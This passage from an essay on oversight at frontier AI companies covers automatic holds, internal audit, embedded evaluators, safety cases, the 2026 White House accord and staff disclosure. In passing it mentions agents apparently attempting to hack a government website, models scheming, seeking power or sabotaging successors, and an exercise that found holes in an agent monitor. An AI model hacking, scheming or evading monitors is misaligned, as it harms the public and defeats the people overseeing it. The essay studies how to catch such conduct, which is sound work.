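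Outside investigators therefore need direct access to the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires, including complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved, and interviews with staff. Interviews matter even when the logs are excellent, because a transcript can show what an agent did on 26 May, but investigators would have to ask the people who saw it why nobody stopped the work.

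Transluce found some evidence without this access, using data it came across on the open web. It reported that agents which seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. OpenAI might be able to settle the question using its own logs, and said it was reviewing Transluce's findings.

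## How can a company make disclosure the backstop?

Outside investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and employees can report only what they have seen. A company that wants disclosure to be a backstop therefore needs main controls that take effect earlier and don't depend on either group. The table describes one possible design, not any company's current practice.

| Control | Trigger | Owner | Who can stop work | How it can fail |
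|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A test result reaches a limit set in advance | Head of safety testing | Nobody has to: the hold is automatic | The test misses the danger, or someone reinterprets the limit |
| Independent review | A request to start a large training run, use a model internally or release it | Panel outside the product and research teams | The panel, by withholding approval | Reviewers depend on the people they review for information or promotion |
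| Monitoring of internal use | Unauthorised access or other suspicious activity | Security team | The responder on duty | Responders misread an alert, or the monitor doesn't cover some systems |
| Internal audit | A yearly plan, random checks or an employee's concern | Chief audit executive | The auditor, until the board committee meets | Executives influence the auditors, or the auditors don't understand AI |
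| Outside audit | A fixed schedule and every serious incident | Firm or institute chosen by the board committee | The board committee, on the auditor's advice | Narrow access, too few staff or other business with the company |
| Board committee | Quarterly reports, holds and unresolved concerns | Independent directors | The committee, even if the chief executive objects | Directors hear only what executives tell them |

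Only the board committee can lift a hold, and it has to give its reasons in writing. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy could waive the launch constraint on the boosters he managed.

The independent panel has to review a model well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A model that company staff already use could also sabotage its successor before anyone outside has tested either one.

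For models used inside a company, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It also recommends rules on who may use the most advanced models and for what, enforced by a dedicated team and an oversight board. It compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes that the others should cover. This works only if the layers don't share a cause of failure, such as one false test report that the review panel, the auditors and the directors all rely on.

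### What an insider can catch

An insider is best placed to catch a false or incomplete report. Suppose an evaluator runs a test twelve times, the model fails twice, and her manager's report describes only the ten successful runs. The report looks complete to the review panel. The evaluator knows about the two missing runs, but an auditor would have to suspect they existed before finding them in the logs.

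Insiders can also notice when reviewers have stopped being independent, even when the written record shows only a unanimous vote. For example, a panel member may learn that the head of product will decide her next promotion, or see colleagues approve a release before reading the evidence.

Pressure to reinterpret a threshold is harder to judge. Say a company has promised to withhold any model that gives "substantial" help with a cyberattack. After a model fails the test, an executive proposes counting help as substantial only if the attacker is a beginner. The old definition may have been too vague, so the change isn't proof of bad faith. But someone who was in the meeting can report that nobody questioned the definition until the model failed. The company can make such pressure easier to detect by requiring the committee to approve any change to a threshold, and by applying the change only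 to later models.

In all three of these failures, people hide or distort something that others know. Disclosure can't make up for a test that missed a danger no one knew about.

### An internal audit function

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes an internal audit team that would check whether a company's risk management works. The idea comes from the "Three Lines Model", which most listed companies use. In this model, the people who build and sell the product have the main responsibility for its risks. Specialists, such as a safety or compliance team, support and challenge them. Internal audit checks both groups and reports directly to the board.

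Directors need this because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. The auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody had tested, sit in on discussions of test results, and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety policy. Schuett thinks this last check is important because pausing development is very expensive, which gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

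He also wants internal audit to receive concerns from employees. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer. The auditors don't work for the research lead, and they can take the case to the board. Because they are part of the company, the engineer can show them sensitive details that would be dangerous to publish.

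Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical role for internal audit. A team that handles concerns also can't credibly audit how well it handles them, so the outside auditor should do that.

When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI company seemed to have an internal audit function. Some have since created related roles, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises leaders who can overrule it, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, so neither is an independent check on decision-makers, as internal audit would be. The closest companies have come to widely adopting Schuett's proposal is a promise that six companies made in September 2026.

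### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. Companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to "empower an internal team" to check that the monitoring and other controls work. They also promise to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and to have an independent board committee receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

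This is close to the bottom half of the table, and it includes the direct line from auditors to the board that Schuett wanted. But the four layers don't require the internal team to be independent of management or a release to wait until problems are fixed, and they don't mention reports from employees. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a lenient evaluator, give it little to look at, and still claim to have kept its promise.

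The accord is best understood as a list of controls that the companies say they will have. There is more public evidence of what they have done on outside evaluation than on the other controls.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organisation, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised in September to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

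According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started to give a team from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access by 15 October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, who have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge.

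Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

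On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each assessor what it considers necessary for a particular evaluation. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures the company's monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities only within that run.

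None of these evaluators is known to have the authority to stop work. Their findings could still lead a company to delay a model, and publishing those findings gives the company a reason to take them seriously. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if they carry little weight in development decisions. In the design in the table, an outside auditor who finds a serious problem would report it directly to the board committee, which could stop the work the same day.

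### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI has proposed writing safety cases for frontier training and said publicly that the outside assessments would complement them.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI shows how an outsider might test a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the model hasn't attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove each claim, so the argument is much easier to check than a general assurance that the model is safe.

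However, some of this evidence exists only after training has begun. A safety case written before a run would have to rely on earlier models, the planned monitoring and a commitment to stop if certain results appear. Someone outside the training team would also need the power to reject it. Otherwise, the safety case would be a useful document but couldn't stop the run. So far, OpenAI's safety cases seem to be more a proposal than a working control.

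### Connecting disclosure to the controls

A company can also learn more from its employees by having auditors interview them in private. An evaluator who has kept quiet about a missing test result may still tell the truth when an auditor asks her whether the report was complete. She doesn't have to decide to become a whistleblower or work out whom to approach. Routine interviews make disclosure part of a standing procedure instead of leaving it to volunteers.

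Auditors should interview everyone on a small safety team. Suppose four people in a team of forty know about a concealed result, and each would reveal it half the time if asked. If the auditors interview ten people at random, they will learn of it about 42% of the time. If they interview all forty, the chance is

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94

This assumes that the four decide independently, which a threat from their manager could prevent. But interviewing everyone also helps hide who talked, as random audits do.

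METR proposed in October that AI companies allow private staff interviews. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It is reasonable to check claims before publishing them, since employees can be wrong. But an employee may be the only source for an unrecorded conversation, and the company can then keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them.

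Staff also need to know that they can talk to evaluators safely. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. An outsider can't tell who is right, but a company can prevent such disputes by listing in advance what employees may tell evaluators and treating anything on the list as authorised.

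The board committee should receive a list of every serious safety concern that remains open after a set time, and every one that the company has closed over the objection of the person who raised it. The list should include that person's own description of the danger. Otherwise managers might describe the concern as resolved, which is how Mulloy saw the engineers' objection before the *Challenger* launch.

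Finally, any external disclosure about a serious danger should trigger a review of why the controls didn't deal with it first. Internal audit could lead the review, unless the disclosure concerns internal audit. The company's response should depend on what the reviewers find, such as that no test covered the danger, that a test found it but someone lifted the hold, or that the employee was mistaken. The review must not try to identify who made the disclosure, or employees will keep quiet next time.

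### A failed test two days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday morning, a safety test shows that users can get past the model's safeguards and use it to plan a cyberattack on a power grid.

In a company with the controls in the table, the result crosses a threshold and the release system blocks the launch. The evaluator who ran the test doesn't have to persuade anyone. On Tuesday afternoon a second team repeats the test, while the review panel and the embedded evaluators read the original transcripts. If the first result was a mistake, the committee can lift the hold and the release may be a day or two late. If it was correct, the product team has to fix the safeguards, however long that takes.

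Now suppose a manager gets around the hold. He has someone rerun the test with easier prompts, files the new result and reports that the first one was an error. The evaluator knows the prompts were different and tells internal audit on Wednesday. The auditors compare the two sets of logs and restore the hold until the committee meets. She still needs some courage, but she has to prove very little, and the release stays blocked while others check.

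In a company that has only a hotline, Thursday's release goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The evaluator tells her manager, who says the safeguards are good enough. She spends Tuesday night deciding whether to report him and calls the hotline on Wednesday. If the company promises to acknowledge reports within two business days, it could still wait until Friday to reply. Even if the handler reads her report at once, he has to find an expert who understands it and an executive willing to delay the release. She could go to a regulator instead, but it would be unlikely to act within a day.

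Some invented numbers show how much the difference could matter. Say the evaluator in the hotline company reports the danger half the time, the report reaches someone with stop authority in time 30% of the time, and that person delays the release half the time. The chance of stopping it is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075

In the other company, suppose the automatic hold works 90% of the time. When someone gets around it, the evaluator again reports half the time, but internal audit restores the hold in 80% of those cases. The chance of stopping the release is

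0.9 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.94

Disclosure adds only four percentage points here because the hold usually works. If the hold worked only half the time, disclosure would add 20 points, bringing the total to 0.70. A backstop is worth more when the main controls are poor. But executives who have weakened the controls may also have frightened the witnesses, and disclosure would then fail when the company most needed it.

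### Paperwork, capture and leaks

Critics can fairly say that such a system will produce a lot of paperwork. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction and might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent on safety work. A delay is justified if it uncovers a real flaw, but it is harder to defend if staff merely fill in forms. Schuett cites the worry that organisations sometimes care more about being seen to have an audit than about what it finds. Employees might also become complacent and assume that a danger is acceptable because so many people have signed off on it.

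The best remedy is to test the controls themselves. Auditors could secretly submit a failing test result and check whether it triggers the hold. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a real exercise of this kind, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Correctly completed paperwork would not have revealed them. A company could drop any form or meeting that never changes a decision and spend the time on more of these tests.

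Capture is a more serious problem, because executives choose and often pay the people who check them. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such ties. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the assignment looks a lot like contract work. Such work may produce valuable research, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

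A company can make capture harder by letting its independent directors choose, pay and dismiss the auditors, and by barring the auditors from other work for the company, as Little Harbor's contract did at Millstone. It can also give the auditors enough staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell works for a security firm, so he may have an interest in more auditing, but he is surely right that six people can't read everything. None of these measures helps if the directors side with management, so employees still need a protected route to a regulator.

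Open channels could also leak secrets. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish general summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because each evaluator with a company laptop is another person a spy could target.

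The company has to compare that risk with what happens if it closes the channels. An evaluator who has a serious concern and nobody trustworthy to tell may give her documents to a journalist, who has less reason to protect the company's secrets and may not recognise which details are dangerous. Internal audit and embedded evaluators give her someone already cleared to read the documents. They are less help to an employee who believes the whole arrangement is compromised. A confidentiality rule strict enough to stop that person from leaking would also stop the disclosure the company most needs.
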